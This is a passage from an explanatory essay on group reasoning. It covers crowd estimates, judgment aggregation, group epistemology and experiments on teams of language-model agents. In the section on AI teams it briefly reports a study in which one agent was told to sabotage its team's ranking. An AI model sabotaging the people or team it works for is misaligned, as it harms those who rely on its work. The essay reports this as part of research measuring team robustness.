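Discussion can also reduce the benefit of averaging, because people adjust their estimates towards one another's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers. Some could revise their estimates after seeing either the average of the others' estimates or the full list. Their estimates became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and people became more confident.

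For example, three people estimate a 100 km distance as 90, 110 and 130 km. Each time they see one another's estimates, each person moves their own estimate halfway to the mean.

| | Estimates (km) | Error of the mean | Members' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 90, 110, 130 | 10 | 367 |
| After one revision | 100, 110, 120 | 10 | 167 |
| After two revisions | 105, 110, 115 | 10 | 117 |

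The mean never improves. The range of the first estimates included the true distance, but an outsider who saw only the final estimates would conclude that the distance was between 105 and 115 km.

The members have nevertheless become much more accurate as individuals, an objection Farrell (2011) raised against Lorenz and colleagues in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. By the diversity prediction theorem, members must become more accurate on average whenever the spread of their estimates shrinks and the mean stays the same. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied that such convergence could amount to "collective tunnel vision". Both sides have a point, because a traveller who has to rely on one person's estimate should want the three to confer, while someone who can average all three gains nothing from their discussion and may be misled by their agreement.

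Later experiments support Farrell's view. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0, then to 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, so nearly all the benefit came from seeing others' estimates for the first time. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) found in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* that people improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the estimates or only an average.

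Influence can improve the group's average too. *Reply to Bruggeman* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) explains that this can happen in a decentralised network, where no one has much more influence than the rest, if more accurate people change their estimates less. In the example, if only the person who said 130 km moved to 110, the mean would fall from 110 to about 103. If the least accurate people changed their estimates least, influence would make the mean worse.

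To find out why experiments on this question disagree, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four of them, with 2,885 people in total, in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They found that the effect of a central, influential person depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose the true value is 100. If four people say 80, 90, 110 and 120, their average is exactly right, and following any one of them would make the group less accurate. If they say 90, 100, 110 and 500, their average is 200, and following a person picked at random would bring the group closer to the true value three times out of four. Lorenz's result about influence therefore does not hold in general.

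### What separates the successes from the failures

On the Wason task, members can check an argument for themselves, so it doesn't matter much who makes it. With faint images or rough estimates, they have to judge the person instead, and they rely on confidence and a habit of treating people as equals. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found evidence for this difference within a single reasoning problem: the surprising correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

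Disagreement also seems to help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion works best when members want the same result but disagree about something. This fits the hidden-profile experiments, in which members who all prefer the wrong candidate have little reason to look for more information. But shared goals may matter less than that conclusion implies. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, people who tackled the Wason task in competitive auctions learned just as much as people in friendly discussions. The paper attributes this mainly to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs, so people can learn from one another without exchanging arguments cooperatively.

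A group can't benefit from a conclusive argument that it never hears. Trouche and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Aramovich and Larson, in which the only member with the right answer sometimes kept it to themselves because they weren't confident. Low rank could have a similar effect, which may be why Torrance's air crews more often failed to adopt a correct solution when it came from the gunner than when it came from the pilot. A chair could reduce this risk by asking everyone for an answer and their reasons before the discussion begins, starting with the most junior. On questions that depend on eyesight or a hunch, however, members may have little reason to give beyond "I'm fairly sure". If one member is known to be much better than the others at such questions, the group may do best to let that person decide.

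## Can a group reason well or badly apart from its members?

The groups in the previous sections mostly answered one question at a time. Courts, committees and companies often have to answer several connected questions consistently. A group's answers can contradict one another even when every member reasons faultlessly.

### The discursive dilemma

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

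| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but their majority votes imply that the defendant broke a valid contract but is not liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different majority supports each premise, and only judge 3 belongs to both.

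The conflict is even sharper in another of List and Pettit's examples, where three employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises. Each premise therefore wins a majority of two to one, yet all three vote against the plan.

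A group can also contradict itself over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September to leave all other spending alone. Together, these decisions would require borrowing. If most members oppose borrowing, the party's positions are inconsistent, even if no member has changed their mind.

### The impossibility result

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, along with the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. The group's judgments must be complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No procedure that meets three conditions can guarantee judgments of this kind.

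Universal domain requires the procedure to work for every combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Anonymity requires that swapping two members' judgments never changes the result. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

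The three judges are enough to prove the result for a group of three. Two accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that these are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the court rejects the third, it must accept that there was both a contract and a breach, and therefore accept the first two statements, which it has rejected. Adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, raises all three totals equally, so the argument covers every larger odd-numbered group. In an even-numbered group, half the members might accept both premises and half neither, and then "both are true" and "they are not both true" have equal support.

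A group therefore has to give something up, and it could drop universal domain if its members' disagreements follow a simple pattern. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's. Discussion may bring a group closer to this pattern, but Martini and Sprenger object that assuming it makes the problem too easy, because it excludes disagreements people really have.

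Giving experts more votes through log-odds weights can make a group more accurate on each question, but its answers may still contradict one another. List explains in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other two conditions, it must always adopt the judgments of one fixed member.

A third option is to leave some questions open. With k questions, a group stays consistent if it accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members support it. With three questions, fewer than a third of the members reject any accepted answer, so at least one member agrees with all the accepted answers. That member is consistent, so the accepted answers are too. For the three judges, this rule would require unanimity. They are not unanimous on anything, so they would reach no verdict.

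### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

Most groups that need an answer to every question will find it easier to drop systematicity. In the premise-based procedure, members vote on each premise and the group accepts whatever conclusion follows. In the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion and the group takes no position on the premises. The group would find the defendant liable under the first procedure but not under the second.

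In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) asked which procedure is more likely to reach the truth. Their earlier short version, *Democracy and Argument*, gives the example of a university that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. Suppose a committee of eleven is considering a candidate who is good at both. Each member judges each quality correctly 70% of the time, and all judgments are independent.

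A majority of the eleven is right about each quality 92.2% of the time. If the committee votes on the premises, it gets both right with probability 0.922² = 0.85. If it votes on the conclusion, each member supports tenure only when they think the candidate is good at both, which has probability 0.7² = 0.49. Since this is below one half, adding members makes a majority for tenure less likely. The probability is 47% with eleven members and 42% with 101.

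The results are different for candidates who do not deserve tenure, because wrong judgments can then lead to the right answer. A member who mistakes a good researcher but poor teacher for a good teacher but poor researcher will still correctly vote no.

| The candidate is good at | Voting on the premises | Voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.0% right | 47.3% right |
| One of the two | 92.8% right | 98.5% right |
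| Neither | 99.4% right | over 99.9% right |

The better procedure therefore depends on how many candidates deserve tenure. If the two qualities are unrelated and half of the candidates have each one, voting on the premises is right 92% of the time overall, and voting on the conclusion is right 86% of the time. Voting on the conclusion becomes the more reliable procedure if fewer than about 26% of candidates have each quality, so that fewer than 7% deserve tenure.

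Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the conclusion also tends to do better when the committee is small or its members are less competent. If half of the candidates have each quality, three members who judge each quality correctly 60% of the time are right about 73% of the candidates when they vote on the conclusion and 71% when they vote on the premises. But the committee would be right 75% of the time if it refused everyone. Voting on the conclusion does better here largely because it leads to more refusals, so this result is a weak reason to prefer it.

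If the group also has to be right for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always at least as good as voting on the conclusion. Whenever a majority of members judge both qualities correctly, there is a correct majority on each quality, but the reverse is not always true. In the committee of eleven, both majorities are correct 85% of the time, while most members are right about both qualities only 47% of the time. These figures are the same in all three rows of the table. This matters for a court that must publish its reasons, or for a government whose citizens want to challenge them.

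The premise-based procedure has weaknesses too, since its result can depend on which questions the group treats as premises. List imagines three experts who vote on whether air pollution exceeds a certain level, whether exceeding that level would put residents at risk of disease, and whether residents are at risk. Their votes follow the same pattern as the judges'. The experts conclude that residents are at risk if the first two questions are the premises, but that they are not if the first and third are.

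Members can also misreport their views on a premise to get the conclusion they want. In the company, the employee who thinks the guard would not work could defeat the plan by pretending to think the danger isn't serious. LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026), a report on Dietrich and List's study of collective intelligence, notes that a group often can't fully achieve consistency, accuracy and protection against such voting at the same time.

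### Assigning premises to specialists

So far, every member has judged every premise. List also considers a distributed procedure, in which separate panels of specialists each vote on one premise and the group derives its conclusion from their verdicts. Specialists should be more reliable on their own question, but each panel is smaller than the whole group, so combining its members' votes adds less reliability.

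A modest improvement in the members can make up for the smaller panels. List calculates how reliable specialists must be for a panel's majority to do better than the whole group's:

| Members' reliability before specialising | Needed with 2 panels of 25 | Needed with 4 panels of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.528 | 0.539 |
| 0.60 | 0.639 | 0.692 |
| 0.75 | 0.832 | 0.910 |

When a group splits into specialist panels, its members have to improve more to match the full group if they are already good or the group is small. If the tenure committee of eleven, whose members are each right 70% of the time, used two panels of five and left one member out, the specialists would have to be right about 78% of the time for each panel to match the full committee.

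When both premises are true, the panels form a conjunctive team, since the group reaches the right conclusion only if both panels are right. If one panel is right 92% of the time and the other 70%, the group is right 64% of the time. A weak panel does more harm than a weak specialist, because colleagues on the same panel can outvote the specialist but nobody can outvote the panel.

### When is a group's belief justified?

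A group's beliefs can be perfectly consistent and still all be false, so philosophers who study knowledge also ask what makes a group's belief justified. Goldman, a leading reliabilist, argued in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality* (2004) for judging social practices by their effect on what people come to know. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, as good eyesight does.

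Goldman later extended reliabilism to the beliefs of groups. He compared voting and other ways of combining beliefs to inference, which can be relied on for true conclusions only when its premises are true. He therefore required the combining procedure to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs when its inputs are true. He also held that, other things being equal, a group's belief is better justified when more members justifiedly hold it and fewer justifiedly reject it. For example, suppose three people believe that a bridge is safe, two because they inspected it and one because of a dream. Although all three agree, only the two who inspected the bridge add to the justification of the group's belief.

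On this account, a group is justified only if at least some of its members are. That seems too strict for some large groups. If 1,001 independent people are each right 55% of the time, a reliabilist would hardly call any one of their beliefs justified. Their majority is right 99.9% of the time, yet on this account the group would have no justification because it has no justified members.

The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn also found Goldman's account inadequate, and in 2019 he proposed a modified account that is still based on reliability. The case of the 1,001 people suggests one reason to apply the reliability test to the group's whole method of forming beliefs, including the members and the rule that combines their judgments. Majority voting would pass this test. The same people would fail it if they needed unanimity to accept a true claim, because they would almost never all agree. They would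 also fail it if they all relied on one source that was right 55% of the time. Under this test, how reliable the members must be depends on the rule that combines their judgments and on what the members have in common.

Jennifer Lackey rejects the idea that a group's justification is the sum of its members' justification. In The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know*, she imagines 99 prison guards who know that only three inmates, Alan, Bart and Chris, could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good evidence that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 justifiedly believe that someone is planning an escape, but for each inmate, 66 guards justifiedly believe that he isn't. If a group is justified whenever most of its members are, this group justifiedly believes both that someone is planning an escape and that nobody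 is.

This is a discursive dilemma about justification. To solve it, Lackey requires that enough members have justified beliefs and that their reasons be coherent when combined. The guards' reasons conflict, so in her view the group is not justified in believing even that there is a plot. A fuller version of her account also requires that the belief would survive if the members disclosed all the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally.

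Lackey's conclusion about the guards is debatable. At least 66 of them must be wrong about who is planning the escape, which is a reason to doubt their evidence. But three witnesses who disagree about the colour of a car can still provide good evidence that there was a car. A reliabilist could say that the strength of the guards' evidence depends on how often guards who disagree in this way are right that there is a plot. If a false rumour had set them all looking for culprits, their agreement would be weak evidence. Dunn accepts that some of Lackey's objections apply to his own account and replies to them.

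Lackey also rejects the opposite view, that a group's reasons are whatever its members jointly agree to treat as its reasons. The view is plausible for juries, which may have to ignore reliable hearsay that a judge has ruled out. A jury can then justifiedly find a defendant innocent even though every juror privately has good reason to think him guilty. But suppose everyone at a tobacco company knows that smoking causes cancer and, to protect profits, they agree not to treat this evidence as the company's. If their agreement settled what evidence the company had, the company could justifiedly believe that smoking is harmless on the basis of a few small studies. Lackey concludes that a group cannot choose its evidence in this way, because what its members know limits what it can justifiedly believe.

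That limit may not apply to every individual belief. Koscholke argues against Lackey that a group can know something that none of its members believes. List's specialist panels show how this might happen. One panel establishes that a contract existed, the other establishes that the defendant broke it, and a clerk's rule combines the two findings. The court may then hold the defendant liable before any single person has put the findings together. The group's reliability still depends on how reliable the specialists are about their own premises, even though nobody believes its conclusion.

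*Group virtue epistemology* (2016) treats a group's competence as nothing more than its members' combined competences, but allows what the group knows to differ from what the members know. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, emphasizes whether the group has handled its evidence responsibly. If a committee hears reports from two specialists and ignores one, irresponsible handling of evidence seems to explain the failure better than a shortage of competent members does.

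### Good inquirers in poor groups, and the reverse

Differences in how members work can also matter when a group decides what to investigate. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, in *The Independence Thesis*, examine the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. They model scientists who repeatedly choose which theory to test. The value of each result depends partly on luck, and scientists see their neighbours' results as well as their own. A method succeeds if the scientist's chance of testing the best theory approaches 1 as research continues.

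A method that succeeds for a person working alone can fail when everyone in a group uses it. Suppose a psychologist usually tests whichever theory has done best so far, but in round n she tests a random theory with probability 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, she will keep trying every theory, and the effects of luck will even out. Suppose her method also has her explore less when she has colleagues to learn from, and with one equally active colleague she lowers the probability to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only about 1.64, so on average she will choose a random theory fewer than two times in her career. If her colleague does the same, the best theory may have an unlucky start and never be tested again.

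The opposite can happen with stubborn scientists. Suppose each one has a favourite theory, tests it with probability 1/n, and otherwise tests whichever theory has done best so far. A scientist who works this way alone can get stuck with a poor theory because they never explore the others. But if every theory has at least one such supporter in the network, the best theory keeps getting tested. Its supporter's neighbours learn how good it is and start testing it too, then their neighbours do the same, until the whole network favours it.

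These scientists are biased, but they respond to evidence. A supporter who tested one theory forever, whatever the results, would not meet Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' standard. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that groups are not fully independent of individuals: if every member has a method that finds the best theory in any network, however the neighbours behave, the group will find it too. The reverse does not hold, as the stubborn scientists show. All these results concern what happens if research continues forever, so they don't show how stubborn researchers should be when a laboratory has only three years of funding.

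In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) doubt claims that real groups succeed because their members are irrational. They discuss information cascades, in which people decide one after another and copy those before them. Suppose each person privately sees a clue that is right 70% of the time. If the first two people choose A, a third whose clue points to B should still choose A, because two clues to one give A a 70% chance of being right. Everyone after that should also copy, so their choices add no new information. A cascade that starts with the first pair who agree is right about 84% of the time, however large the crowd grows. If 101 people each followed their own clue, their majority would almost always be right.

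Someone who follows their own clue against the first two looks irrational, because they are right only 30% of the time. Rich and Liu argue that cascades can be understood in terms of cooperation to find the truth. On that view, the person who refuses to copy gives up some of their own accuracy so that others can learn from their clue. A group could get the same benefit without that loss of accuracy by asking everyone to report their clue separately from their decision.

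### Can diversity beat ability?

In an influential 2004 paper, Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a group of diverse problem solvers can do better than a group of the best individuals. In their model, solvers take turns trying to improve a solution, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve it further.

Suppose four designs for a bridge are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ava can turn either of the two worst designs into the best one but cannot improve the design worth 3. Ben can improve only the design worth 3, which he turns into the best. If they start from a design picked at random, Ava averages 3.75 points alone and Ben 2.75. Two people like Ava still average 3.75, because both get stuck on the design worth 3, but Ava and Ben together always reach 4.

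Hong and Page's theorem generalises this case. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution alone, that every solution except the best has some solver in the population who can improve it, and that one type of solver is best on average. In a large enough population, the top performers will all be copies of the best type and will get stuck in the same places. A large random group will almost certainly include every type, in which case it never gets stuck. In a population with equal numbers of Avas and Bens, the ten best are all Avas, while ten people picked at random include both types 99.8% of the time.

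In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out a gap in the theorem's statement, which closes if no two solutions have the same value. Her larger complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. It compares a group with copies of one person, and its assumptions guarantee that the group will succeed and that the person will sometimes fail. The example of Ava and Ben supports her on this point. The theorem proves that choosing people by their individual scores can produce a badly matched team, but it doesn't show how often real experts resemble identical copies.

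Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which the best solvers were not all identical. They placed 2,000 solutions with random values around a circle, and each solver looked for better ones by jumping ahead three fixed distances. Random groups usually outperformed groups of the best individuals. Thompson argued that randomness explained this success, since randomly chosen methods often work well in computing. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity was still the better explanation. The best individuals often used similar jumps, so random groups tended to include a wider range.

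Singer's reply explains why random groups did well in the simulation, but the result also depends on the kind of problem. When solutions have random values, knowing which jumps worked on one problem helps little with the next. In another paper from 2019, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied how random the values were and found that groups of the best individuals could do better than random groups when the problems had more structure. This fits how we ordinarily think of expertise, since an engineer's experience with one bridge is useful only if other bridges behave similarly.

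The model also leaves out much of the harm weak members can do, because its solvers never mistake a worse solution for a better one. An unhelpful member wastes a turn at most. If Ben sometimes replaced the best bridge with a worse one he preferred, adding more people like him could lower the group's score, as a clumsy partner does in Demski's rock piles. Ava would then need a way to reject his changes, and her skill at judging designs would matter as much as the variety of their methods.

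## Do teams of AI agents outperform their best member?

Researchers can test a team of AI agents more thoroughly than a team of people. They can run the same agents alone and together, give one of them extra knowledge, or make one sabotage the work. In experiments, some teams have succeeded nearly twice as often as a single agent, and others less than half as often. The outcome depends mainly on whether the work can be divided and how the agents combine their answers.

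### Finding the expert and using the expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents with no assigned roles. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then talked for four rounds, speaking in random order, and voted on the team's answer.

Three of the tasks came from psychology experiments on people. In NASA Moon Survival, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by how much they would help it survive. Lost at Sea is the same problem for people escaping a yacht fire. Student Body President is a hidden profile task about four candidates. A team's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct rank, so putting the third-best item first adds two.

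One agent received all the expert information, and the researchers either told the team which agent it was or said nothing. If naming the expert reduces the error, the team had trouble identifying the expert. Any remaining shortfall comes from the team's failure to use what the expert knows.

| Average error | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
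| NASA Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference, so their problem was making use of the expert. On Student Body President, it removed a little under half of the shortfall. A team of four experts did about as well as one expert working alone, so discussion by itself did not cause the errors.

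The researchers had told the agents to start from the expert's complete ranking and avoid averaging. They also used a program to search for better instructions for the Moon task. In the best version, the agents were told that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy, yet the team's error was still 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert.

The transcripts suggest that teams fall short of their expert because they compromise instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more often fell further short of their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that more often deferred to the expert did better. Pappu and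 colleagues suspect that developers have trained the models to be too agreeable, but they did not test this against models without such training.

They say that human groups, unlike these teams, reliably perform as well as an expert member whom everyone can identify. The difference may be smaller than that, because people in Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiments kept treating their partners as equals even after seeing who scored higher.

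The shortfall widened as teams grew from two agents to four and then eight. Each team had only one expert, so the expert's share of the final vote fell from a half to an eighth. This is good evidence that non-experts dilute an expert's influence, but it doesn't show that adding equally good agents would make a team worse.

Compromise also seems to protect a team from a bad member. In another test, no agent had expert information, and one agent was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the team. The team's error barely rose. Giving every member a similar say in the team's decision limits how much any one member can help or harm it. However, each version of this test had only three runs, and a saboteur with a less obviously bad ranking might have done more damage.

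All these tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that are far behind those of late 2026.

### How far short of the best member?

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 questions from each of five standard tests. They report that the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. They chose the best member separately for each question, so the teams were compared with the share of questions that at least one member got right, a score no single model could reach.

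| Percentage correct | Best single model | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5 (GPT-5) | 83 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 (o4-mini) | 73 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 44 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29 (GPT-5) | 14 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
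| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 (GPT-4o-mini) | 61 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Teams that did not know which member was the expert roughly matched their best member on most tests, but did not beat it. Compared with the best single model, which is the usual standard, they fell short by 1% to 3% on four of the tests and by 14% on MATH-500. With 100 questions, the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

When the researchers told the teams which member was the expert on each question, the teams beat their best single model on four of the five tests. Nobody could do this in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to choose the experts. But the result shows that agents can use some of their teammates' knowledge when they are told who has it. The other team members included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

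### What debate adds to a vote

In these mixed teams, discussion did better than a plain vote on every test. The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5 was right 29% of the time and none of the other three models was right more than 15% of the time. The weaker models can outvote GPT-5 in a vote, but in a discussion it can persuade some of them to change their answers.

Discussion helps less when the agents are copies of one model and none is reliably better than the others. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with several forms of debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revised their own before voting.

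| Average percentage correct | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

Voting made these teams much more accurate than any one of their members, as we would expect from Condorcet's theorem, and debate added nothing to that gain on average. With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes from the arithmetic test, where voting was right 99% of the time and the best form of debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods were right about 73% of the time. Five-round debates usually did worse than two-round debates.

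Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent's belief works like an urn of balls. Suppose an agent has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 60% of the time. In a debate, it sees an answer from an identical agent and adds a ball for that answer. With probability 0.6 the share of right balls rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. On average, the share is

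0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6,

which is where it started. Further rounds change individual beliefs but leave the expected share at 0.6. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale.

In the model, a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. People often find the right answer more persuasive. For example, they usually adopt the right answer to the Wason task once they hear the argument for it. If agents could recognise good arguments equally well, debate would raise their average accuracy. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

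A team's performance also depends on how its answers are combined. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) compares picking the best of the agents' answers with blending them into a new one. The blended answers lost to a single model more than 80% of the time. With a good selector, adding a much weaker model (Claude Haiku) to a strong and varied team was associated with more wins. A selector that recognises good answers makes the task disjunctive, meaning that one good answer is enough, so even a weak member can help.

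### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team often uses several times as much computing as a single agent, which could account for its success. To remove this advantage, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on "thinking tokens", the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The questions required linking several facts, such as who wrote a certain book, where that person studied and when the university opened.

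The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across two question sets and four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). In the sequence, agents worked through the question in steps. In the ensemble, they answered separately and a judge picked one answer.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequence | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
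| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 41.1 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, neither a single agent nor a team can do much useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was clearly more accurate than the teams. Debate, the strongest kind of team overall, needed a limit of 5,000 tokens to match the single agent's accuracy at 1,000.

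Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let C be everything the single agent can read, and let M be the messages that a team's agents write from C. Any method of getting the answer from M also works for someone who has C, who could first write M and then apply the method. The lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher from C than from M.

The argument assumes an agent that makes perfect use of what it reads, but real models can lose track of a long or confusing text. To test this, Tran and Kiela replaced some of the tokens in the material with random ones. The single agent did better than the sequence of agents when they replaced 30%, but the sequence did clearly better when they replaced 70%. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Teams therefore seem to help when the material is misleading enough to throw off one line of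 reasoning, but not when it is merely longer.

The argument also applies only if the team starts from the same information as the single agent. It doesn't cover a team whose members gather different information, and Tran and Kiela did not test agents that use tools such as web search.

### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that use tools in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They have since enlarged the study to 260 configurations, each combining one model, one task and one way of organising the work. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

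The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team with the same total computing budget. In an independent team, agents worked separately and another agent combined their reports without checking them. A centralised team had a coordinator, a decentralised team debated, and a hybrid team had a coordinator and also debated. The changes in the table are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

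| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
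| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effect varied very widely between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three quick steps in a fixed order, which a single agent carries out by itself. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the materials that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work. The messages between them used up much of the budget.

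Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A capable agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. The table fits this only loosely. In office work, a decentralised team did slightly better than a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time, and on the command line most teams did worse than a single agent that succeeded only 34% of the time. In a further check on 16 pairs of models and tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help 94% of the time. But the effect behind it is no longer statistically secure once the analysis allows for there being only six kinds of task, so the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb. If it holds, teams of this kind will help with fewer tasks as single models improve.

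The study also produced a formula that picks the best way to organise the work in 87% of the configurations that the researchers had held back. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported the same percentage for an earlier version of the study, which had 180 configurations and four tasks. Teams of any kind brought almost no gain on the two tasks added since, which were command-line work and fixing software.

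The study reports that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These much-quoted figures estimate, from records of what the agents wrote, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination, not how much more often teams failed. Kim and colleagues put the increase in the rate of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent teams failed 63% of the time, compared with 53% for single agents, or 1.18 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

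Dividing the work can also make a team faster without making it more accurate. If a share p of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law from computer science says that s workers can finish at most

1/[(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast as one. Five agents could work up to 3.6 times as fast if 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% is. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with one to five copies of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The agents had 20 programming jobs, some of which depended on others. Teams gained the most speed when 18 of the jobs were independent, and almost none when 16 depended on one another. Even in the best case, teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were well below the limit, so coordination had a cost there too.

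Teams can also divide work by role, with one model planning and another carrying out the plan. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that some of these mixed pairs scored up to 27.8 points higher on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, than any same-cost combination of teams that used one model for both roles. On FinanceBench, where the models were about equally good, mixing them did not improve the score. These results compare kinds of team, so they don't show that a mixed pair would beat its better model working alone.

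### When extra agents stop helping

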